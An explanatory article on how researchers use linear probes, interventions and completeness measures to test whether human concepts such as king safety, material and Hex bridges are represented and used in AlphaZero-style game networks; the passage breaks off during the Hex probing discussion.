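# Explaining AlphaZero-style networks with human concepts, and the problem of combining them

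## What an AlphaZero network is, and what it means for a concept to capture part of it

AlphaZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind. It reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without learning from human games. It evaluates positions with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody wrote any chess strategy into those numbers. Human chess players have centuries of theory and a vocabulary that includes terms such as passed pawns, open files and the bishop pair. Researchers want to know how much of what the network has learned can be described in that vocabulary.

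Suppose a player says "White's king is unsafe", and AlphaZero, playing Black, sacrifices a knight in an attack on that king. Whether the network contains a quantity that tracks how exposed a king is, and whether that quantity explains the sacrifice, are separate questions. The network could track the king's exposure accurately even if AlphaZero sacrificed the knight only because doing so wins a rook three moves later.

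The remark is one of the most ordinary in chess, but it also combines several smaller concepts. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a handwritten evaluation, contains a formula for king safety. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, list some of its components: the number and type of pieces attacking squares around the king, the strength of the king's shelter, the number of pawns nearby, and a penalty for standing on a flank without pawns.

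### The network and the search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which replaces the handwritten evaluation and specialised search of a conventional engine. Given a position, the network's policy head returns a vector **p** of probabilities, one for each possible move. Its value head returns a number v, the expected result of the game, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win.

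The program uses these outputs in Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Each simulation follows one path from the current position through a tree of possible continuations, favoring moves that have been visited little so far, that have high probability under the policy head, and that have led to positions with high values. The program runs many simulations per move (800 in the training games of McGrath and colleagues) and counts how often it tried each move from the current position. The shares of those visits form a new set of move probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than the raw **p** because the search looks some moves ahead.

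Training turns that improvement into a loop. The program plays a game against itself, choosing its moves by MCTS, and stores **π** for each position along with the final result z. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the value head towards the actual result, the middle term pulls the policy head towards the search's choice of moves, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The updated network then guides the next games. The formula has no terms for chess pieces such as kings and bishops. Even so, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against it. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so much of its chess knowledge is presumably in the network.

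The chess version that concept researchers have studied most is the one McGrath and colleagues trained for a million steps. Its input is a stack of 119 planes of 8 × 8 numbers, which encode the current position, the seven before it, castling rights and a few counters. This input passes through twenty residual blocks, each of which computes something from its input and adds the result to that input. After each block the network holds 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. Each convolution inside a block (the basic computing step) combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so it takes several blocks to compute even a bishop's reach across the whole board. The two heads take the activations of the twentieth block as input.

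Most studies of concepts examine this network alone and leave out the search. McGrath and colleagues left it out deliberately because they wanted to study the "intuitive" side of the play rather than the truth about a position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) also works from activations, but in a different kind of chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters. Work from 2025, described in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), is an exception because it compares AlphaZero's activations along strong and weak lines of the search.

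The omission matters for the knight sacrifice. AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, and the policy head may have given the sacrifice a probability of only 4 per cent before the search showed that it works. A perfect account of the network would explain that 4 per cent and the value given to each position further down the tree, but it would not explain the choice of move until someone combined them the way the search does.

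### Concepts, single and composite

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to each position. For the bishop pair the function is

c(position) = 1 if the side to move has both a dark-squared and a light-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

The concept of mobility has a wider range of values, which depend on how many squares the pieces attack. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but keeps the values between 0 and 1, which for chess mostly means rescaling them.

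This definition is broad enough to include the number of pieces on the e-file plus the number of moves played so far, which no one would want as a concept. Its practical benefit is that a computer that can evaluate the function can label a hundred thousand positions without human help. The drawback is that "king safety" has to mean a particular formula. The available one comes from Stockfish's programmers, and a grandmaster may well disagree with it.

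A composite concept is built from other concepts. They can be combined logically. In McGrath and colleagues' list, for example, a knight fork is present when a knight attacks two pieces of higher value *and* is *not* pinned to its king. Concepts can also be combined in a weighted sum, like the material count that beginners learn, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The Stockfish evaluation of that period, as Silver and colleagues describe it, was also a weighted sum, with many more terms, each a handcrafted feature.

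Concepts can also be combined by their order in time. "White sacrifices the bishop on h7, then checks with the knight on g5" joins two events, and reversing them gives a different attack. Such a concept does not quite fit the definition, because a single position contains no future moves. An analyst has to define it on a line of play, or on the position together with the continuation that a strong engine predicts. For every method of combining, the number of possible composites grows far faster than the number of concepts used to build them.

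### Linear probes and the score r²

To find out whether a concept is present in a layer, researchers train a linear probe. The probe predicts the concept's value as **w** · **z** + b, where **z** contains the layer's 16,384 activations, **w** contains a weight for each activation, and b is a constant. McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They also penalised large weights so that each probe would rely on only a small fraction of the activations.

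For concepts with a range of values the test score is the coefficient of determination:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Suppose four test positions have mobility scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a probe predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8. The errors are 1, 0, 1 and 0 in size, so their squares add up to 2. The true scores differ from their mean of 5 by 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the squares of these differences add up to 20. So r² = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A probe that predicted 5 every time would score 0, a perfect one would score 1, and a bad one can score below 0 on new positions. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and similarly rescaled the accuracy, so that guessing scores 0 and 90 per cent correct scores 0.8.

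The probe is deliberately weak because a powerful one could compute the concept itself. The input already contains everything there is to know about the position, and no layer can add information to it. A powerful enough program could compute king safety from the bare board or from the activations, so its success would reveal nothing about the network. A linear probe instead detects information that the network has put into a convenient form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a decoder the extraction needs.

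This is also why McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes on the raw input, and on random numbers attached to each position. If a concept scored 0.2 from the input and 0.8 from the tenth block (invented figures), that would be good evidence that the blocks in between had computed information about the concept.

The score has no natural threshold above which a concept counts as present. A middling score can also result from the probe's limits. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of activations, one per square, that are active wherever the opponent's queen can be captured. A probe restricted to few weights might use only the squares where queens are usually captured, and so miss captures elsewhere, even though the network represents them all.

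### Decodable, used, complete

The claim that human concepts capture part of a network may mean that an analyst can read the concepts from the activations, that the concepts drive the output, or that they account for some share of the output.

A concept is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations. McGrath and colleagues found that many human chess concepts are decodable. But a probe may succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself. Kings tend to be in more danger while the queens are on the board, so part of a king-safety probe's score could come from detecting queens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives a similar example of a part-of-speech probe that relies on word frequency, and adds that later layers may never use the information a probe decodes.

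A concept is *used* if altering its representation changes the network's output. Showing this takes an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the input or to the activations. One can change the input by, for example, removing a pawn from in front of the king, and then compare the outputs. But chess concepts are linked, so it is hard to change one alone. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. Moving the queen out of reach of capture exposes the king to check, so one cannot change whether the queen can be captured without also changing whether the king is in check.

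Changing the activations avoids this problem. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and lets the computation finish. The experimenter can also erase the information that a probe has found and see whether performance suffers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes erasure experiments from 2021 in which a probe's accuracy did not necessarily match how important the erased information was for the task. With all of these methods, the altered activations may be unlike any that a real position would produce, and the output may then be nonsense.

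There is evidence that a network uses concepts related to king safety. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that follows AlphaZero's training method. They converted each layer's activations into move probabilities and found puzzles where a middle layer preferred the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the final output preferred another, usually a quiet move. They then measured how much each layer favours various chess concepts, including king safety and threats, and found that the late layers favour safe play. When they shifted the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. The experiment shows that changing representations tied to human concepts can change the move, though it tests safety preferences as a group and does not isolate king safety.

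The clearest demonstration that a network can contain decodable information without using it comes from outside games. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) describes an image network trained to count the shapes in a picture. The network divides the picture into patches and carries a list of numbers for each. In the final layers, a linear probe on a patch containing a shape could recover the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet replacing that patch's numbers with those from a picture with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers the probe did poorly, but the same replacement changed the answer from 1 to 2, so a weak probe score does not show that the network isn't using the information. A counting network differs greatly from AlphaZero, but AlphaZero's residual blocks copy activations forward by default, so some of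 what they carry is probably left over from earlier computation.

A set of concepts is *complete* if one can recover the network's outputs from it. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a score for networks that sort inputs into classes. They keep only the concept scores of each input (how strongly its activations point along each concept vector), train a small extra network to rebuild the layer's activations from those scores, and let the rest of the original network finish the job. The completeness score is

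η = (A_c − a_r) / (A_f − a_r)

where A_c is the best accuracy that anyone can reach from the concepts alone, A_f is the accuracy of the original network, and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they lose nothing.

One of their networks sorted film reviews into positive and negative with an accuracy of 0.9, and four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so the four concepts allowed an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.888. Concepts that allowed an accuracy of only 0.7 would have had a completeness of 0.5.

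AlphaZero's value head returns a number rather than a class, so the score needs adapting. Kůr and colleagues instead use the smallest root mean squared difference between the network's outputs and any outputs that can be computed from the concepts. A complete set of concepts has an error of 0. They also show that the error stays small when the layer's activations can be closely reconstructed from the concepts, as long as the rest of the network does not magnify small changes too much. Their method compares the concept-based outputs with the network's own, while Yeh and colleagues compare both with the correct answer. Comparing with the network's outputs seems better for chess, because if the network misjudges exposed kings, a complete set of concepts should reproduce that misjudgement.

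In a simpler test of the same kind, McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output from a weighted sum of concepts, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. A poor fit could mean that a concept is missing from the list, or that the network combines the listed concepts in a way that a weighted sum cannot express.

A model can use every concept in a set and the set can still be badly incomplete. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that depends on several yes-or-no concepts, each as random as a coin toss, and outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are true. Changing any one concept changes the output, so the model uses each concept as fully as possible. But someone who knows the values of all but one concept can only guess the output, so the completeness of the set without that concept is 0. Adding it raises the completeness to 1.

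Chess has small cases like this. In endings with kings and pawns, much can depend on which king has the "opposition", meaning that the kings face each other and the other side has to give way. When both kings are on one file with nothing between them, who can claim the opposition depends on whose turn it is and whether the number of squares between them is odd or even, and knowing only one of these doesn't help.

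A set of concepts can also be complete without being a useful explanation. A list of what stands on each square, together with the rest of the input, is complete by definition, since the network computes everything from it. If we only want to explain the value head, a list containing just the value head's output is complete too. Neither list would help the player who asked about White's king. A high completeness score is informative only when the list is much shorter than the input and a person can understand each entry without consulting the network.

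## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes to look for 209 human chess concepts at every depth of AlphaZero's network and at many stages of its training. They took 93 of the concepts from the code of Stockfish 8 and wrote the other 116 themselves. Separately, they tried to predict the value head's output from a handful of the concepts. They released a preprint in 2021 and published a shorter version with a few added observations in PNAS in 2022.

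### Stockfish's evaluation as a list of concepts

Stockfish was a convenient source because its programmers had already written functions for many of the concepts in chess books. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, describe these functions in a later version, Stockfish 14.1. Material adds up the pieces by type and location. Imbalance gives a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, especially the bishop pair. Mobility counts the safe squares the pieces can move to, and space counts the secure squares in the centre. Threats scores features such as attacks on the opponent's weak squares, and king safety scores dangers to the king. A function called "winnable" lowers the score in endings that are hard to win, such as queen against rook. The program computes each function once for the middlegame and once for the endgame, blends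 the two values according to the material left on the board, and adds up the results.

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for Stockfish's total score as well as for the functions that make it up, so their list of concepts includes both composites and their parts.

Many of the researchers' own 116 concepts are simpler yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether the side to move is in check, whether it can capture the opponent's queen, whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move, or whether the side to move has a pawn pinned to its king. Others are counts, such as the difference in the number of pawns.

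McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games, removed duplicate positions and sampled from the rest. Each numerical concept had 100,000 training positions and 30,000 test positions. Balancing the yes-or-no concepts left fewer training positions for the rare ones, though never fewer than 50,363. Since all the positions come from human games, the scores measure how the network represents the kinds of positions humans reach, which may differ from those in the games AlphaZero played against itself in training.

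The researchers used a separate probe for each combination of concept, depth and saved version of the network. With 209 concepts and 21 depths (the raw input and twenty blocks), each version had 4,389 probes. They plotted each concept's scores as a surface over depth and training time, and called this a what–when–where plot.

One edge of that surface shows the scores for the raw input, and another shows the scores for the network before training, when its weights are random. The untrained network is a useful control because it already turns the board into 16,384 mixtures of the input, some of which could help a probe by chance. If scores are low along both edges and high elsewhere, training must have made the difference. Probes for randomly assigned labels scored zero everywhere.

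Predictive V-information is the information that an observer with limited computational power can extract from data. For an observer who can only use linear functions, this quantity is proportional to the r² of the best linear function. A rise in r² from one block to the next therefore measures how much more information about the concept such an observer can extract.

### Where and when the concepts appear

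From about 64,000 training steps on, a probe at the tenth block predicts Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. This is a strong result for a network that never saw a human game or a Stockfish evaluation. Still, up to a quarter of the variance remains unexplained, and at an r² of 0.75 the probe's typical error would be half the standard deviation of the scores.

For many other concepts, scores stay low in every block until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise steeply over the early blocks and level off, typically around the tenth. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network has finished computing these concepts by then, and that the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside the concept set. If so, the concept set explains little about what half of the network's blocks do. One exception is the threat of checkmate in one, whose score keeps rising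 through the later blocks.

Probe accuracy for some concepts peaks in the early blocks and then falls. For example, a probe can predict Stockfish's imbalance score from early blocks but not from the last one. Material also becomes harder to predict from the later blocks after about 100,000 training steps, which is surprising because it is the most basic quantity in chess evaluation. This is possibly because the value head only has to predict the result. A player two queens ahead is hardly more certain to win than one who is a single queen ahead, so the later blocks can lose the exact count without harming the prediction.

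Several pawn concepts score near zero at every depth and every stage of training. The network may not compute them, or it may hold them in a form that a sparse weighted sum misses. Pawn structure does affect the evaluations of at least one other strong network. Since version 12, Stockfish has included NNUE, a small neural network that can replace its handwritten evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson found that, other things being equal, NNUE rates positions higher when the opponent has doubled pawns (two on the same file). They didn't test AlphaZero, so its low scores for pawn concepts remain hard to interpret.

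DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the probing on the original network. The nearest substitute is Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that has published networks with AlphaZero's architecture, including versions saved during training. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) reports similar probing results for these networks, so the findings are less likely to be specific to DeepMind's training run.

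### Threats and the queen that can be captured

Stockfish's "threats" function is one of the concepts the probes predict poorly. Yet they accurately predict whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one, both of which a chess player would call threats. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues report that as AlphaZero gets stronger, the probe for Stockfish's function fits better at first and then worse.

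If linear probes can decode each part of a weighted sum, a linear probe can decode the sum too. Suppose one linear probe predicts concept A and another predicts concept B. Three times the first probe plus twice the second is also a linear probe, and it predicts 3A + 2B. Its error is three times the first error plus twice the second, so if both errors are small, the combined error is fairly small. Stockfish's function must therefore contain something that the activations do not encode linearly, or that the penalty on large weights keeps the probe from gathering from across the chessboard.

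A likely cause is that the threats function contains conditions. An attack on a piece matters much more when nothing defends the piece, so a sensible threats function has to test for "attacked *and* not defended". Suppose a layer perfectly represents "attacked" and "defended" as separate numbers A and D, each 0 or 1, but has not computed the combination. If all four cases are equally common, the best linear prediction of the combination is 0.25 + 0.5A − 0.5D.

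| Attacked | Defended | True value | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1 | 0.75 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| no | no | 0 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | 0 | −0.25 |

Each of the four predictions is off by 0.25, so the squared errors add up to 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.75, which gives an r² of 1 − 0.25/0.75, or about 0.67. But if the analyst counts every prediction above 0.5 as a yes and the rest as a no, all four answers are correct and the probe scores the maximum of 1.

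The same composite, read from the same activations, can score 0.67 or 1 depending on the measure used. McGrath and colleagues scored Stockfish's threats function by r², and the capturable queen and the mate threat by the share of correct answers. Some of the gap between the threats function's score and the other two may come from this difference in measures alone.

The test positions also differ. The yes-or-no probes were tested on balanced sets, while the probe for the threats function was tested on positions in the proportions in which human games produce them. If the queen can be captured in 20 of 1,000 ordinary positions, a probe that is right 95 per cent of the time, both when the queen can be captured and when it can't, scores 0.9 on a balanced set. On the 1,000 ordinary positions, it correctly flags 19 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 49 others.

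Even with identical scoring, there would be no reason to expect a perfect match, because Stockfish's programmers chose particular bonuses for particular attacks and nothing in AlphaZero's training rewards agreement with those bonuses. The score may rise at first because the network moves closer to Stockfish's formula as it begins to register attacked pieces, and fall later because the network learns to evaluate attacks better than the formula does.

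The probe score of a composite concept thus depends on whether the network represents the parts, combines them under the same conditions, and gives them similar weights. A low score doesn't show which of these is missing. A high score can also mislead, because one large part can account for most of it. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated how much each function contributes to Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, and attributed 57 per cent of the variation to material, 15 per cent to "winnable" and only 9 per cent to king safety. Their version of Stockfish and their positions differ from those of McGrath and colleagues, but a probe could probably still predict the total score fairly well with almost no information about king safety.

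### Predicting the value head

The probes show what one can read from the activations. To connect concepts with the output, McGrath and colleagues left the activations aside and fitted a formula from the concepts straight to the value head:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_N c_N + b)

Here c₁ to c_N are the values of the concepts in a position, w₁ to w_N are their weights, and b is a constant. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and the value head also ends with it. The researchers chose the weights that minimise the average absolute difference between v̂ and the network's v over 100,000 positions. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, the researchers avoided the more usual squared difference because it made the pieces look systematically less valuable.

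In the simplest version, the only concepts are the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose the fit gives a pawn a weight of 0.2, a knight 0.6 and a queen 1.8 (invented numbers). A player who is up a knight but down two pawns gets tanh(0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.20. An extra queen gives tanh(1.8), about 0.95, and a second extra queen raises this only to about 1.00.

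Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives piece values on the scale that beginners learn. Averaged over three training runs with different random starts, these values settle close to the conventional ones after 128,000 training steps. Pálsson and Björnsson applied a similar method to Stockfish's NNUE and also found values close to the textbook ones, though somewhat lower for pieces other than pawns. Of the concepts on the list, material is the one that people and these networks most plausibly share.

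McGrath and colleagues then used six of Stockfish's functions together: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, space and threats. They divided each by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Before training, no weight differs significantly from zero. Material and space are the first to get significant weights, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow after 8,000 steps, and their weights grow substantially from 32,000 steps on, when many of the probe scores also rise. Imbalance gets a small weight at 32,000 steps but soon drops back to about zero.

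Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, found much the same order by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He wrote his assessment before seeing the other results. At 16,000 steps the program evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games against the 32,000-step version. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version 79 times and lost once, and Kramnik attributed the difference mainly to king safety in positions with unequal material. By 128,000 steps the program had become much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. This is one expert's reading of a few hundred games, but it is based on the moves played rather than on probes or fitted weights.

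Judging how completely the formula explains the value head requires knowing what share of the head's output it fails to explain. McGrath and colleagues do not report this figure in the paper or its appendices. It cannot be inferred from the weights, because a formula based on piece counts can have exactly the conventional piece values and still be badly wrong about individual positions. For example, it gives the same value to two positions with equal material, even if White has a winning attack in one and Black has a winning attack in the other.

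Pálsson and Björnsson predicted the output of Stockfish's neural network, NNUE, from a weighted sum of the thirteen functions in Stockfish's handwritten evaluation. This explained less than 50 per cent of the variation. A table in their paper divides the explained share among the functions, including 0.412 for material, 0.187 for "winnable" and 0.055 for passed pawns. These contributions should add up to the total r². They add up to 1 for the handwritten evaluation but 0.75 for NNUE, and the paper does not explain why this differs from the figure of less than 50 per cent. Even if 0.75 is the right total, a quarter of the variation is unexplained. Stockfish's programmers wrote these concepts for Stockfish, so their loose fit to its own network gives little reason to expect such concepts to explain AlphaZero almost completely.

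To see what was missing, the two researchers looked through positions where the handwritten evaluation and NNUE disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. NNUE was generally better at judging threats that take several moves to develop, such as forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The handwritten formula for king safety was particularly weak. It often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and it contributes only 0.019 to the explained share for NNUE, compared with 0.086 for the handwritten evaluation. Much of the gap therefore seems to involve familiar ideas that the available formulas capture badly, and less of it involves ideas that humans have not named.

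The regression covers only the value head, and its averaged weights for material and mobility do not explain some differences in the moves AlphaZero prefers. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening that begins 1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6 3 Bb5, many players today consider the replies 3…Nf6 and 3…a6 equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times by the same procedure, from different random starts. Two of the networks gave 3…Nf6 probabilities of 92.8 and 88.9 per cent. The other two gave it 5.5 and 7.7 per cent and strongly preferred 3…a6.

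### Twelve positions with a queen about to fall

A probe's errors can be as informative as its score. McGrath and colleagues examined the probe for Stockfish's total score at the tenth block of the fully trained network, where it was most accurate. They looked at the 0.05 per cent of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

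The journal version specifies that the capture is part of an exchange. In a typical case, Black's queen would have just taken White's, and White would be about to recapture. Stockfish's evaluation function counts Black as a queen ahead because it uses the pieces currently on the board, even though material will be level after White's next move.

The researchers trace this to a difference between the two programs' searches. Stockfish searches deeper while an exchange is in progress, so its evaluation function can ignore captures that the search will handle. They describe AlphaZero's search as running to a fixed depth, which means it may stop halfway through an exchange. Its network then has to evaluate a position where, for example, a queen is about to be captured, and it can only do so if it encodes a little look-ahead. An Alignment Forum post, *ASoT Natural Abstractions and AlphaZero*, describes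 this example as unsurprising because Stockfish's handwritten evaluation leaves out captures that are one move away.

Both accounts can be true, but NNUE poses a problem for the part about AlphaZero's search. Pálsson and Björnsson found that NNUE also detects forks and promotion threats without any search, even though it works inside Stockfish, whose search would find many of them anyway. They also mention an explanation they attribute to the 2021 preprint, that AlphaZero's network picks up tactics because it learns to suggest moves and evaluate positions at the same time. NNUE only evaluates, so learning to suggest moves isn't necessary either. Networks may learn to detect tactics simply because detecting that a queen will be lost helps them predict the result.

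The probe was trained to agree with Stockfish, but in these 12 positions it differed from Stockfish in the direction of the better judgement. This is probably because the network's activations contain its own estimate of who is winning. That estimate agrees with Stockfish's score in most positions, so a probe that picks it up does well on average, but where they differ, the probe follows the network. The probe labelled "Stockfish's total score" therefore detects at least partly something other than that score.

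Twelve extreme cases out of 30,000 cannot show how common this is. The ordinary errors, which make up most of the unexplained variance, may have different causes.

### From decodable to used

The outliers are an example of confounding, where a probe detects a quantity correlated with a concept instead of the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues raise this problem with their own method. Such correlations are common in chess. For example, the side with more pieces usually has more mobility, space and threats.

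The regression on the value head has the same weakness. Suppose the value head depended on material alone, and Stockfish's formula measured material slightly differently from the network. Mobility would get some weight in the fit because it carries extra information about who has more material. A concept can therefore be decodable from the activations and help predict the output even if the network doesn't use it, since both facts could result from the network's estimate of who is winning.

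Evidence that a concept is not used can be somewhat stronger than evidence that it is. Stockfish's imbalance score gets almost no weight in the regression, and a probe cannot read it from the last block. McGrath and colleagues treat the two findings as consistent. The value head is shallow, passing the last block's activations through one small convolution and a linear layer, so a quantity that no linear probe can find there will probably not affect the evaluation directly. Earlier blocks may still have used it to compute something else. The bishop pair may also still affect AlphaZero's evaluation, because it is only one of the things the imbalance formula rewards and the low weight applies to the formula as a whole.

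Another of their objections is that concept definitions are subjective. When a probe for king safety does badly, the network may lack the concept or Stockfish's formula may be poor. The comparison with NNUE shows that the formula can be at fault. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that NNUE must have some concept of king safety because it evaluates attacks so well, yet its evaluations agree poorly with the handwritten formula. An analyst who relied on that formula alone could have concluded that NNUE lacked the concept, even though it evaluates king safety better than the formula does.

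The controls can show that a concept is easier to read from a trained network than from an untrained one, but there is still no threshold for saying that a network represents the concept. With an r² of 0.4, the network might have a rough form of the concept or a different concept that overlaps with it, and the controls cannot distinguish between the two.

Changing the board position could reveal more, but as with the pinned queen, one concept cannot be changed without changing another. McGrath and colleagues knew of statistical methods for estimating the causal effects of concepts, but these methods require an assumed diagram of what causes what, and the researchers did not want to rely on one that might misrepresent the network. They acknowledge that their results are correlations.

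The study asked whether AlphaZero's representations have anything in common with human concepts, a more basic question than how to explain its play. If a strong network's representations had nothing in common with human concepts, people would have little hope of understanding a faithful account of its decisions. The question was open for a network trained without human data. Probing gives persuasive evidence of common ground, since many human concepts are far easier to read from the trained network than from the board or from an untrained network. Even so, the paper describes its results as "far from a complete understanding" of the system.

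Chess also made the test unusually easy to set up, because the method needs a function for every concept and engine programmers had spent decades writing such functions. In less well-defined areas, nobody can write a reliable function for whether an argument is fair or a plan is reckless. Researchers can instead define a concept with a set of examples, as is common in work on image networks, but the concept then depends on who chose the examples, which makes it much more subjective than king safety already is.

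A list of human concepts also cannot include ideas that no human has had, and better formulas would not change that. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes looking at a machine through human knowledge as a bias that limits what researchers can discover. McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to work without a list. They used matrix factorisation to split the activations into recurring patterns, but most of the patterns they found in the later layers remain unexplained.

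## Hex: whether a concept that can be read off is also used

The chess probes did not establish whether AlphaZero uses the concepts detected in its network. The board game Hex allows a more direct test, because researchers can build positions that the program wins only if it plays the way a particular concept requires.

Hex has a diamond-shaped board of six-sided cells, and two players take turns placing stones on it. Black wins by joining the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of black stones, and White wins by joining the left and right edges. Stones never move or leave the board. A game cannot end in a draw, and the first player can always win with perfect play.

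### Bridges, edge templates and dead cells

An opponent can easily block a chain that grows one cell at a time, so players look for patterns that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the bridge, two black stones that do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If White takes one of these cells, Black connects the stones by taking the other. A bridge is a virtual connection, which *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) defines as a set of cells that lets a player connect two groups of stones even if the opponent moves first.

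An edge template guarantees a connection between a single stone and one of its owner's edges. Suppose a black stone is in the second row from the bottom and the two cells just below it are empty. If White plays in one of them, Black plays in the other and reaches the edge.

A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it. For example, an empty cell is dead if black stones occupy four consecutive cells of the six around it. The other two neighbours touch each other, so a white stone in the empty cell could only connect cells that are already adjacent. A black stone there would also add nothing, because the four black stones already form a chain that touches both of those neighbours.

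Black has captured a pair of empty cells if Black can answer a white stone in either cell by playing in the other, which leaves White's stone dead. The two cells in the edge example are captured because, after White plays in one and Black plays in the other, White's stone is bordered by Black on four consecutive sides: the original stone, the reply, and the bottom edge, which the cell touches twice. Neither player should spend a move on captured cells.

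Unlike king safety, these concepts have exact definitions and provable consequences. A bridge guarantees a connection anywhere on the board, whatever surrounds it, as long as its two shared cells are empty and Black replies immediately when White plays in one of them. An experimenter can therefore copy a bridge to another part of the board and add other stones around it, whereas in chess it is hard to change one concept without changing others.

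The concepts "bridge A" and "bridge B" can both hold while the chain that needs them is not safe. Suppose both of Black's bridges rely on the same empty cell, and Black has no other route. White can play in that cell and attack both bridges, and Black can save only one.

### Probing the network

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues tested nine Hex concepts. Four were patterns in the interior of the board: the bridge and three larger patterns that contain bridges, called the crescent, the trapezoid and the span. The others were edge templates, dead cells, captured cells and two kinds of ladder. A ladder is a sequence in which an attacker runs along an edge and the defender has to block every move. The defender holds out in a ladder "bottleneck", but in a ladder "escape" a stone further along lets the attacker break through. The same five researchers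 also wrote *Where, When & Which Concepts Does AlphaZero Learn?*, a related manuscript that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unpublished.

Lovering and colleagues used agents from Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, which had applied the AlphaZero method to train about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. They mainly studied a 9×9 agent. Its network has 8 layers of 512 neurons, and its search examines 64 positions per move. It won 92.2 per cent of its games as Black against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. A perfect player would win every game as Black, so the agent was very strong but not perfect. The researchers repeated the main experiments on three other agents, with 2, 4 and 8 layers.

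They trained linear probes on each layer, as in the chess study, but generated the positions by computer instead of taking them from games. For each concept, they made 2,500 boards by placing its pattern in different locations and adding random enemy stones. The boards without the concept had the same kinds of stones, but with the pattern's stones moved to random cells.

A probe might do well on such boards just by learning where stones tend to be. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the cells, using the same random rearrangement for every board. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but their patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real boards minus the accuracy of a probe trained on the shuffled ones. If the two accuracies were 0.95 and 0.70 (invented figures), the selectivity would be 0.25.

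Selectivity is high for the interior patterns and edge templates, and lower for dead and captured cells. It is also low for ladders, but for a different reason. Probes detect ladders easily even on shuffled boards, perhaps because ladders run along the edges and so have few possible arrangements. Without this control, ladders would have looked like one of the network's best-learned concepts.

Lovering and colleagues also compared two versions of these patterns. In the short-term version, stones link the pattern to the player's edges, so using it wins the game. In the long-term version, the pattern stands alone, and using it helps the player but doesn't decide the game. Probes detect long-term concepts most accurately in the middle layers and short-term concepts in the final ones. Results were similar for the threat of checkmate in one in chess.

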